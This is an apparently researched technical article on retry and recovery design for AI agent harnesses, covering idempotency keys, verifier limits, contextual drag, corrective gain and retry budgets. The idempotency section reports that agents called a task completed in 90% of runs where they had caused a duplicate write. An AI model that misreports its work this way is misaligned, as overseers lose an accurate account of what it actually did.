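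A weak verifier limits what retries can achieve. Suppose the harness keeps trying until the verifier accepts a result, and the verifier accepts correct work with probability *t* and wrong work with probability *f*. If the attempts are independent, the accepted result is correct with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. If *p* = 50%, *t* = 95% and *f* = 80%, the accepted result is correct only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a single unchecked attempt. The gap between *t* and *f* in this example matches the largest that any reviewer in the study achieved. If the verifier accepted only 5% of wrong work, the accepted result would be correct 95% of the time.

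Wrongly rejecting good work seems to do less damage. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, the code still passed its tests after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. But the harness still has to run the extra round, and the losses added up over twenty requests when they rejected half of all correct work.

### Side effects and unknown outcomes

Reading a file twice or setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice is harmless because these actions are idempotent. Charging a card, sending a message or inserting a new database row usually isn't idempotent, and a timeout doesn't show whether the action took effect.

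*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations that can look the same from outside, even if the harness checks and finds nothing. The table shows how many times the action finally takes effect in each.

| Response to the timeout | The request never ran | The request is still running | The request ran, but checks do not show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original request identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
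| Retry with a new identifier | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry is justified only if either the service guarantees that repeating the request with its original identifier cannot cause a second effect, or the evidence shows that the first request has ended, has had no effect and cannot have one later. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it happens to cause no duplicate.

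#### How request identifiers work

A request identifier, often called an idempotency key, is a label that the caller attaches to one intended action and sends again with every retry of it. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that uses a database transaction, a group of changes that the database saves together or not at all:

1. The service inserts the identifier into a table that allows each identifier only once, and carries out the action in the same transaction.
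2. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, it waits for the first to finish.
3. If the first succeeded, the service returns the stored receipt without acting again.
4. If the first failed, the database removes its entry and the second request may act.
5. If the second request has the same identifier but different content, the service rejects it.

If a reply is lost, the agent can safely resend the request or check on it by its identifier, but only if the service supports this. Other 2026 systems, such as Atomix and Cordon, apply transactions to agents' tool calls or run compensating actions afterwards. Compensation is weaker protection, because a customer refunded for a double charge has still paid twice for a while.

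#### Checking first

Where a service does not accept identifiers, the runner should check the outcome before it retries a payment, a message or a database write. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that does this. After an unclear error, it waits, checks whether the intended change exists, and retries only if the change is missing. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. The reduction is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because the tests used one small model with 25 runs per condition.

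The remaining duplicates are unsurprising, because a check can come too early. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the write in just 0.5% of runs, but they duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way.

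Li proves that even careful checking cannot remove this risk. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually send the request again. If the request is only delayed, every check before it arrives gives the same result as if it had been lost. When the delay is long enough, the agent therefore sends the request again, and the action happens twice.

If the maximum delay is known, the runner can wait that long, allow for any lag before changes become visible, and then check. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a maximum of one hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. When the harness automatically attached request identifiers to every write, the rate was 94% and runs took a minute and a half.

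Sometimes the earlier attempt has no outcome yet. In the payment tests of *FinalityBench* (2026), even a query to the authoritative record returns "unknown" until the payment has settled. If the agent sends the charge again with a new identifier before then, it creates a second charge.

A check that misses recent changes can be worse than no check. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28–31% of writes when they had such a check, compared with 13% when they had none. They usually asked the simulated human operator when they had no way to check, but trusted an empty result when they did.

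#### What must stay the same

Changing something between attempts is good advice when a failure persists, but it is dangerous when a write may already have gone through. In that case, the retry has to keep the same identifier and content. When services accepted identifiers on every write, Li counted 432 retries of late requests that reused the original identifier, and none caused a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent made up a new identifier, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

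Wording alone can cause a model to make this mistake. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct identifier together with an invalid one. The model retried with the correct identifier in 10 of 40 cases when they labelled the invalid one "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such errors. A safer design is for the harness to create one identifier for each intended action, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

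Computing the identifier from the content is a common alternative. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes it from selected input fields and returns the first result if the same request arrives again within 24 hours. But the identifier changes if the model rewords one of those fields, and two identical orders would count as one even if the customer wanted both. If an agent stops on Friday evening and someone restarts it on Monday, the 24 hours will have passed, and the identifier may no longer prevent a second payment.

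Switching suppliers while the outcome is uncertain is also unsafe, because the second supplier cannot check whether the first has already acted. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), the system blocks a switch during that uncertainty and records which supplier to ask about it. It allows the switch after a definite failure, where the first supplier confirms that it did nothing.

Many tools lack this protection. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one protocol, ACP, requires an identifier when ordinary programs change a checkout through its web interface, but not when agents do so through its Model Context Protocol interface. Repeating a request through the agent interface can repeat the payment and the order.

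This limits where a harness can use the automatic retries that work well for downloads. When Li's harness silently retried every timeout and server error, the share of runs with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%. A harness should therefore retry on its own only when the action is a read, is idempotent or carries an identifier that the service honours. A reviewer may not notice a duplicate, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused one.

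### A proposed law of recovery

The formula for repeated attempts gives full credit for a success however much it cost. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a relation that includes the cost. It connects two measures:

- **Expected Recovery Regret (ERR)** is the average extra loss from an agent's way of recovering, compared with the best possible way under the same disturbances. Losses add up over the steps of a run, and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. They set γ to 0.9.
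- **Efficiency Score (ES)** is RR / (1 + λ*C*). RR is the share of runs that succeed, *C* is the cost as a fraction of the most expensive run observed, and λ, set to 0.5, determines how much cost matters.

The relation is

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ)

so with γ at 0.9, the predicted regret is ten times the shortfall in efficiency. Suppose one retry policy succeeds in 90% of runs at a tenth of the maximum cost, and a more persistent one succeeds in 95% at four fifths of it. Their scores are 0.86 and 0.68, and the predicted regrets are 1.4 and 3.2. Extra retries can thus raise the success rate and still make the policy worse, which the simple formula cannot express.

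Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Thinking V1, four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The disturbances included delays, malformed replies, changed data formats and partial tool failures. Agents succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a recovery method and 94.7% with FORTIFY, the method Vuddanti and Chittiprolu developed. Predicted regret fell from 6.88 to 1.86 with FORTIFY, and observed regret fell from 7.17 to 1.87.

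This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The derivation assumes much of its conclusion by taking the average loss to be proportional to 1 − ES. It also replaces the failure rate, 1 − RR, with 1 − ES and treats the difference as small. For FORTIFY, the failure rate is 0.053 and 1 − ES is 0.186, so the difference accounts for most of the predicted regret. Because the best possible recovery policy is unknown, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu use the best policy they tested in its place. That policy should then have zero regret, but the lowest observed regret they report is 1.87.

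The score may still help a team compare retry policies over many runs, as long as costs do not vary too much. It cannot be used to judge a single failure, for which the mixed-failure calculation is more useful. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu also found that the relation breaks down when a few very expensive runs dominate the average, because observed regret then rises steeply while the prediction stays flat. Failure loops produce this kind of run, so a team needs a hard limit even if its efficiency score is good.

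## What the next attempt should be told about the failed one

Most harnesses leave a failed call and its error message in the context and ask the model to continue. The common assumption is that because the message comes from the tool itself, a model that has read it should be less likely to repeat the mistake. Sometimes this clearly works, as it did for the flight-booking agent and the coding agents that learned which tests had failed.

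But the record also contains the failed call, and often the reasoning that led to it. Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they read. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) describes how agents imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow. A longer context therefore gives the agent more feedback, but also more of its own behaviour to copy.

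### Contextual drag

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong solution left in a model's context pulls the next attempt towards similar errors, an effect they call "contextual drag". They tested eleven models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of exam questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

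The experiment used only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, along with wrong solutions from those models. Each tested model attempted every problem 16 times with no wrong solution in the context, 16 times with one, and 16 times with two. When there was a wrong solution, the prompt included instructions to check it step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution.

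The table shows the average accuracy of six of the models over the four maths sets.

| Model | Problem alone | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on maths, and often more on the other tasks. The two proprietary models in the table lost little, but this is weak evidence that strong models are immune. Because of the cost, Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on maths, using just 60 problems chosen to be hard for the open models. These problems were well within Gemini 3 Pro's ability.

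In the Game of 24, the models reused parts of the wrong solution. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, and two answers are more similar when fewer edits turn one tree into the other. Answers written with a wrong solution in view were more similar to it than answers written without one.

Even when the prompt said the solution was wrong and warned against copying it, accuracy remained well below the level reached when the models saw only the problem, on every task except general-knowledge questions. Cheng and colleagues separately examined the runs in which the model had correctly judged the solution to be wrong. In these runs, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no solution in the prompt, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

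A harness that asks a model to keep improving its last answer may make that answer worse. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own solutions, its accuracy fell gradually with each round. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of solutions under majority voting, where the model produces independent solutions and the most common answer is chosen. Majority voting suits maths problems with a single short answer, but it is harder to use for an agent whose attempts change files or send messages.

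The remedies helped, but none restored full accuracy in every case:

- **Revising the solution.** The model rewrote the wrong solution before using it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 33% this way, compared with 27% with the original solution under a similar prompt and 47% with the question alone.
- **Filtering the solution.** The model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the wrong solution, then used it to decide which steps to keep. This raised the score to 44%. Both methods at least double the cost of an attempt.
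- **Training the model to start over.** Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to reuse correct solutions and start afresh after finding an error. With a wrong solution in view, accuracy rose from 18% to 41% on one maths set, but by only two to seven points on the other three. The model also became worse at using correct solutions.

In these tests, the model was told at most that a solution was wrong, not where or why. The results therefore apply most directly to an agent that sees its old code and the words "tests failed", and less to one that sees an error message such as "the date must be in the future".

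### Corrective gain

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) uses tool calls with real error messages to study whether recording a failed call makes the model more or less likely to repeat that exact call.

Let *C* be the context before the attempt, *a* the failed call and *o* the error message. P(*a* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes *a* after reading *C*. The corrective gain is

*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

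The gain is positive if the record makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

To find out which part of the record is responsible, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message, *n*, which acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked. This splits the change into two terms:

- copying term = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log P(*a* | *C*)
- meaning term = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)

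The copying term measures the effect of having the call in the context, and the meaning term measures the additional effect of the error message. The two terms sum to −*G*.

Gumaan measured both in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One test environment was a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files. The other used short Python programs, each with a planted bug, and the Python interpreter's real output.

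The gain was negative for every model. Recording the failure multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8 on average. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct one, its share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure varied widely between models, from 43% for the smallest to zero for two of the others.

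The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The meaning term was small and also made a repeat more likely, perhaps because an error message often names the tool and argument again. For the Python programs, the error output slightly discouraged a repeat, but the copying effect was much larger.

Agents repeated a failed call about as often after a bare error category, or after a detailed message with a hint about the correct argument, as after the standard message. A repeat was more likely when the error quoted the failed call or when the same failure was recorded two or three times. An agent already in a loop therefore becomes more likely to stay in it as it records more failures.

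### Comparing the remedies

Replacing the failed call with a description generated by the harness, such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted", removed 76% of the effect. The harness already knows the type of error, so this needs no extra model call. A bare "attempt 1 failed" reduced repetition at least as much, so the benefit came from removing the failed call. The model still needs the diagnosis to write a better call.

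An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat.

Gumaan then let one model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The model always output its most likely next token. A repeat here means a failed call identical to one that had already failed in the same run.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
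|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept the record but blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used a description and blocked the exact call | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step, which Gumaan treats as a clean restart, multiplied exact repeats of the failed call by 2.6. Deletion returned the model to the context in which it had made the mistake, and a model with deterministic output will make the same mistake again. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum, because a run that makes the same failed call six times contains only five repeats.

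Fewer repeats did not mean more solved tasks. The instruction not to repeat raised the number solved from 10 to 14 of the 24, although its effect on repetition could have been chance. The description cut repeats by about half, but the model solved two fewer tasks. About 18% of its actions were prose where the harness expected a tool call, and changing how failures are recorded could not fix that.

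Blocking the exact call also had a limit. In one run, the model made the same badly formatted file-write request five times. With the block in place, it kept the faulty request and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which made each call new but no better.

Gumaan measured the negative corrective gain using planted mistakes that the models were unlikely to make themselves, so the probability of a repeat started near zero and had little room to fall. In the free runs, where the failed call was the model's own first choice, keeping the record instead of deleting the step reduced repeats from 80% to 31%. For this model, the usual record was worse than a description but much better than no record.

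### The Context-Contaminated Restart Model

Yang reaches the opposite recommendation and advises clearing the context before every retry. His Context-Contaminated Restart Model assumes that an attempt consists of *T* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability, ε₁, on any attempt whose context contains an earlier failure. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are therefore

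*p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* for the first attempt, and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T* for each later one.

The chance of success within *K* attempts is

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)]

With a clean restart, every attempt has the first attempt's chance of success, which gives the formula for independent attempts.

Yang fitted the model to results from a coding agent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, 17.4 percentage points more than it did. To match the observed figure, *p*₁, the chance that a retry succeeds, has to be 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that the error rate per step is 3.4% on the first attempt and 23.9% on retries, 7.1 times as high.

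If these figures were right, clearing the context would cut the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from nine to two.

However, the data do not show that contamination caused the gap. Yang chose one unknown number to match one observed result, so the close fit was guaranteed. Verdent describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say that they shared a context. Differences in difficulty between issues explain the scores equally well. If the agent had a 94% chance of solving 81.2% of the issues on any attempt and no chance of solving the rest, it would also score 76.1% and then 81.2%, and clearing the context would gain nothing.

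Yang's other data make this explanation more plausible. OpenHands, a coding agent that started each attempt afresh, solved 26.8% of tasks on the first attempt and 44.1% within five. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure within five would be 79.0%. This gap is about twice as large as Verdent's, and USEagent's is similar. Yang attributes the OpenHands and USEagent gaps to differences in task difficulty, which his model leaves out.

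### Why the advice on clean restarts conflicts

Deterministic output explains most of the conflict. Gumaan's model always produced the same call when it saw the same context. Agents often run with some randomness, so a clean restart can produce a different call. Cheng and colleagues ran their open models with randomness, and those models usually did better when given only the problem than when they were also shown a wrong solution. This result supports Yang's advice more directly than his own fit does, at least when the record contains no useful diagnosis.

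The two papers also define a restart differently. Gumaan deleted one failed step and kept the successful steps before it, which led the model back to the same decision. In Yang's model, a restart clears the whole attempt, so a new run can take a different path from the beginning.

The two papers also use different outcomes, since Gumaan counted exact repeats and Yang calculated the chance of finishing a task. An agent can avoid exact repeats and still fail, as the blocked file request shows. In Gumaan's runs, the agent solved 8 tasks with the clean restart and 10 with the usual record, far too small a difference to show which is better for completing tasks. Yang's predicted gain comes from his formula, so neither paper measures whether a clean restart helps a capable agent finish its work.

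Model size probably matters more for the harm done by keeping a record. In each model family Gumaan tested, the larger model had a weaker tendency to copy. If the trend continued, the corrective gain would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan warns against using the estimate as a prediction.

Anthropic noticed a similar improvement when it tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software issues. The updated model was more likely than older ones to try several solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. This was an impression from reading the runs, and the model is now old.

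No published test appears to measure corrective gain, or to compare clean restarts with descriptions of the failed attempt, on the large models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is the small loss found for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on maths problems, and neither is a current leading model. A team using a newer model would have to run its own comparison, preferably one that counts finished tasks as well as repeated calls.

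### When keeping the failure helps

In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a code-writing system solved 37.8% of 225 exercises on its first try and 60.0% of the remaining ones on its second. Identical, independent tries could not produce this rise, because the easier exercises tend to be solved first. Something from the first try must have helped the second, most plausibly information about what had gone wrong. The success rate then fell to 37.5% on the third try and 20.0% on the fourth. Switching the same model to a slower reasoning mode raised it to 46.4%, so the model could solve some exercises that it had repeatedly failed in the original mode.

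*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of when a record of failures should be worth keeping. It treats a solution as a path through a tree, with the model choosing one of several branches at each step. After a failure, the model tries to identify the step that went wrong, and that step becomes less likely in later attempts.

Suppose a task requires ten choices with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 paths is correct. Learning that the last choice on a failed path was wrong rules out only that path, while learning that the first was wrong rules out 512. If every failure reveals the earliest wrong choice and the agent acts on this, it needs at most eleven attempts, compared with an average of about a thousand if it guesses independently each time.

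Real diagnoses are less reliable, so the theorem allows for mistakes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed grows no faster than

*nWm* + (*nW* / (*r*η)) log(1/γ) + (1/*r*²) log(1/δ)

Here *n* is the number of steps and *W* is the number of options at each step. After *m* failures through the same wrong step, the model identifies that step with probability at least *r*. η is how strongly the model then avoids it, γ is the lowest probability the model gives to a correct next step, and δ is the accepted chance of failing anyway. The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to task length, but it can grow exponentially when attempts are independent.

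This result depends on several conditions:

- The model must give a correct next step some chance at every point.
- It must identify the earliest mistake often enough. If it can find only mistakes in the second half of the path, its chance of choosing the right first step may not improve for 2^(*n*/2) attempts.
- It must act on the diagnosis by making the faulty step less likely.
- It must not resume from a point that it has already found to be wrong.

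The agent with the invoice problem shows why the second condition matters. Its first mistake was choosing to edit the module that prints invoices. If the next attempt is told only that the edit did not fix the totals, it may try another edit in the same module. Telling it that the printing module does not calculate the totals rules out every edit there.

GPT-OSS-20B did not meet the third condition in the contextual-drag tests, because it often recognised that a solution was wrong but was still influenced by it. Wolf and colleagues found that large reasoning models also fail the fourth condition by returning to paths they have already rejected. Their experiments are limited. A four-billion-parameter model often found the first error in simple arithmetic and equations, but sometimes identified a later step instead. In two small reasoning models working on competition maths, most self-corrections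 changed the chance of success only slightly, some reduced it, and a few raised it greatly.

Under the theory, recording guesses about what went right is also risky. If the model marks a faulty step as sound and favours it, a correct solution becomes less likely.

### Separating execution from diagnosis

Wei proposes keeping the failure history out of the next attempt altogether. His design divides the information about a run into two contexts that must not overlap while a step is running:

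- The **execution context** contains the step's inputs, the files and results it may use, the current state of the run and the remaining budget.
- The **diagnostic context** contains the failure history, earlier versions of the plan and the planner's notes. Only the parts of the system that plan and recover can read it.

Diagnostic information may reach a running step only through the planner, as part of a new plan version. This prevents old errors from influencing later steps unnoticed and makes it easier for a person to trace what the agent knew when it acted. It also keeps a long failure history from filling the execution context.

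Hiding the original error message from the step that runs next has drawbacks. If a model enters a past date for a flight, it cannot see the resulting error, so another part of the system has to work out the correct date and supply it. A plain retry starts from the same information as the failed attempt, so with deterministic output it will probably fail in the same way. A later step that needs the same expired credential may have no record that it expired. If the planner misinterprets an error, the running step cannot check the planner's account against the original message.

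The rule is also hard to apply to repairs, because they change a step's configuration but not the plan's structure. Wei assigns authentication errors to repair. Swapping in a new credential gives the model no information about the failure, but changing an instruction to "use a future date" gives it part of the diagnosis.

A looser version of Wei's untested design could keep the full history in the diagnostic context and have the harness pass a short factual description of the failure to the next attempt. This would retain most of the protection against copying while still telling the model what caused the failure.

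### One failed call, four records

Suppose the private code library rejects the overnight agent's request for the "billing-core" package because the credential has expired. The harness could record this in four ways.

| Record | What the model reads about the failure | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | The exact request, followed by "access denied: credential expired at 00:00" | A capable model may stop asking, but a small one may copy the request |
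| Clean restart | Nothing | The agent requests the package again |
| Generated description | "The download of billing-core failed because the credential expired at 00:00. It will keep failing until the credential is renewed." | The agent turns to work that does not need the package, or reports the problem |
| Separate contexts | Nothing, while the recovery part of the system reads the full record | The harness renews the credential or hands the task over before the step runs again |

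The third and fourth records suit this failure best. If the harness has permission to renew the credential, it doesn't need to tell the model that the credential expired. If it lacks permission, the description can keep the agent from repeating the same request for the rest of the night.

The quality of a description depends on how well the harness can identify the error. If the library had returned only "not found", the harness should pass on those words without guessing the cause. Some failures also require more detail. An agent that entered the wrong date needs to know which date the tool rejected, and an agent repairing a program may need to see the faulty line. Gumaan expects descriptions to work less well in such cases, because removing the failed action can also remove the evidence needed to correct it.

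Whichever record of the failure it uses, the harness should save the full request outside the model's context, because a person who takes over the task may need it. If the failed call was a payment, the harness also needs the saved request identifier for any retry, because after a clean restart the model's context may not include the earlier payment attempt.

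## Retry budgets: what to count and where to enforce the limit

A good record of a failure can improve the next attempt, but the harness also needs a retry budget to determine when to allow no more attempts. To define one, a team has to choose its unit, its size, which actions count against it, and what the harness does when an action would exceed it.

"At most three retries" is ambiguous because the count might restart for each tool, each step or each run. If the agent replans after three failed retries and the new plan contains the same step, that step might get three more. A retry budget covers only repeats of the same step. A recovery budget also covers repairs, new plans and the model calls that diagnose the failure, so an agent cannot exceed the limit by switching from one kind of recovery to another.

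### What each unit misses

| Unit | What it limits well | A run that stays within the limit and still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Repeats of one call | The agent may call each tool three times, but it invents a new tool name after every failure |
| Steps | Long chains of single actions | In one step, the agent starts fifty paid searches in parallel |
| Tokens | Use of the model | The agent writes one short email and sends it to 400 customers by mistake |
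| Money | The bill | The agent works cheaply but locks a shared database all night |
| Elapsed time | Slow or hanging runs | The agent spends $50,000 in less than an hour, as the ledger agent did |
| Depth of nested recovery | Repair agents that start further repair agents | The agent starts 200 repair agents, none of which starts another |

Pan (2026) cites a benchmark in which 466 of the agents' 513 retries were calls to tools that did not exist. A harness that counts attempts separately for each tool name would record many new calls and few repeats, so it should also count failed calls across the whole run.

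Steps are a poor measure of resource use because they differ so much in size. *Handling Overload*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large services running, reports that requests per second were a similarly poor measure of server load, since one request can need far more computing than another. Google had more success measuring processor time directly.

Money is closest to what most teams want to limit, but the harness can count only spending that passes through it. In an unverified post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes an agent that reached the limit on one account and ran up $453 in a day on other accounts.

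A team therefore needs several limits, and the run should stop at whichever it reaches first. For the overnight runner, these might be three attempts at any failed call, $5 and two hours for each issue, and one level of nested recovery. Emails, payments and other actions that affect people outside the run need a separate count, because they can do a lot of harm while adding almost nothing to the run's cost.

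### How nested retries multiply

Suppose the library that downloads packages tries each request three times before it reports an error. The tool built around it calls the library up to three times, and the agent calls the tool up to three times. Every layer has a modest limit of three, but together they can send

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests

The layers send the 27 requests one at a time and stop at the first success. If each request independently has a 50% chance of success, they send about two on average, and the nesting adds almost no load. If the credential has expired, they send all 27. Nesting therefore does the most damage when retrying is useless, and ordinary tests with brief faults are unlikely to reveal the problem.

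Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, another chapter of the same book, gives an example in which three layers each make four attempts, so one user click can cause 64 attempts on an overloaded database.

Developers may overlook retries that a library makes by default. An old version of LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, retried a failed model call up to six times by default, according to its documentation page *Dealing with API Errors*. That allows seven attempts including the original call, so two further layers of three attempts each raise the maximum to 63 calls.

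Google's remedy is to let only the layer directly above the failing service retry. When that layer gives up, it returns the error "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above it pass the failure on. In the overnight runner, the download library would handle the timeouts. The harness would then block further calls to the package server for a while and tell the model plainly what happened, for example "the package server did not answer three requests over ten minutes".

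AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns that teams often build recovery logic for each component and never test the components together. A team can test nested retries by blocking the package server, starting one agent, and counting the requests that arrive at the blocked address.

### How the cost of an attempt grows

A limit on attempts also hides the growth of the context. Suppose the first attempt reads 20,000 tokens and each failure adds 5,000 to the record. The second attempt reads 25,000, the third 30,000, and the tenth 65,000. In general, *n* attempts that start from *S* tokens and add *a* each time read

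*nS* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. Here that is 200,000 + 225,000 = 425,000 input tokens, more than twice the 200,000 that ten clean restarts would read.

Caching changes the price of the input but not its length. If the provider caches the unchanged beginning of the context, the model processes 20,000 new tokens on the first attempt and 5,000 on each of the other nine, or 65,000 in all. The remaining 360,000 come from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten attempts cost as much as 101,000 uncached input tokens. The tenth attempt costs about half as much as the first, although its input is more than three times as long.

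The saving disappears if the provider discards the cached text before the next attempt, which can happen when the harness waits a long time between retries. An edit near the beginning of the context has a similar effect, because the provider has to process everything after it again. In the worst case, the team pays full price for all 425,000 tokens.

A token budget has to specify how much a cached token counts. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user first reported about 9.31 billion "billed tokens", then corrected the description because 97.9% of them were cached text that the model had reread. Counting cached tokens at full weight would greatly exaggerate the cost, but ignoring them would hide the problem the user had noticed, that the model reread the same large contexts over thousands of turns without any result.

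Rereading cached tokens can still be expensive. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026) analyses the company's archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. Half of all input tokens came from 52 sessions, which used a mode that restarts the model almost immediately after every turn. When an agent in this mode waited for something, each check reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, so a check that rereads 300,000 of them costs as much as 30,000 new tokens.

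### Ratio budgets and circuit breakers

Google limited retries to keep clients from overwhelming a service that was already having problems, not to cap spending.

Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100, so it rejects 100. A second later, the clients resend those 100 along with 10,100 new requests, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. A second after that, it rejects 300. The retries take up capacity that new requests need, and if the server crashes, its traffic moves to other servers and may overload them. The overload can persist even after the number of new requests falls.

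With a limit of three attempts per request, 1,000 requests still become almost 3,000 if a service rejects nearly everything. Google therefore adds a ratio budget, under which each client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. This reduces the total to about 1,100. The reasoning is that clients need few retries if only a few servers are overloaded, and retries will not help if most of them are. A simpler budget in the other chapter allows each process 60 retries per minute.

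A circuit breaker can also block new requests. It tracks how often calls to a service fail, and when failures pass a threshold, it "opens" and refuses every call without contacting the service. After a pause, it lets a test call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker "closes" and calls resume. This gives the service time to recover and saves callers from waiting for answers that will not come.

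Google uses a gradual form of the same idea. Each client counts its requests over the past two minutes and how many the service accepted. It then refuses a new request on its own side with probability

max(0, (*requests* − *K* × *accepts*) / (*requests* + 1))

where *K* is usually 2. A client with 300 requests and 100 acceptances refuses about a third of new requests, and one with 300 requests and 200 acceptances refuses none.

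A ratio budget is a poor limit for a single agent. It grows with activity, so an agent that makes 10,000 calls is allowed about 1,000 retries, but a healthy run of twelve calls is allowed only one. A failure loop can even enlarge the budget, because the harness may count each reworded search as a new request. The ratio makes more sense when the harness computes it over all the agents that use a service. Google notes that its own throttling similarly works less well for clients that send requests only occasionally.

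### One limit per run and one across runs

AWS adapts these ideas to agents by recommending retry budgets at two levels. A cap on each run stops a single agent from retrying forever. A shared counter counts retries across all runs in progress, and once it reaches its limit, the system refuses all further retries.

Suppose the package server is down all night and each of the 30 issues needs a package. With three retries per run, every agent stays within its limit, but together they make 90 retries on top of 30 initial attempts. If the runs also share a limit of 12 retries, the first four agents use it up. The other 26 make one attempt each and stop, so the server receives 42 requests instead of 120.

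The shared counter has to be in a fast database that can check and increase a number in one atomic operation. Otherwise two agents could both see one retry remaining and both use it. AWS calls this counter a circuit breaker, but it counts retries instead of measuring the failure rate, and it doesn't block first attempts. The first attempt of a later run can therefore show that the server has recovered.

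The team still has to decide when the shared count should fall again and which services share a counter. If all services shared one, retries against the broken package server would use up the retries that another agent needs for a brief fault in the issue tracker. A separate counter for each service avoids this, perhaps with a higher limit on the total.

### Enforcing a budget

Reminding the model of its remaining budget can help it plan, but the harness has to enforce the limit. Codex now does both, according to *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). It periodically tells agents how much of their shared token budget remains and aborts their turns when the budget runs out.

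The harness should check the budget before each call. If it checks afterwards, an agent with $1 left can make a call that costs $3. The excess may be tolerable for one agent, but agents running in parallel can all overspend at once. If ten agents share a remaining $10 and each is about to make a call that could cost up to $3, merely checking the balance lets all ten proceed, and they may spend $30.

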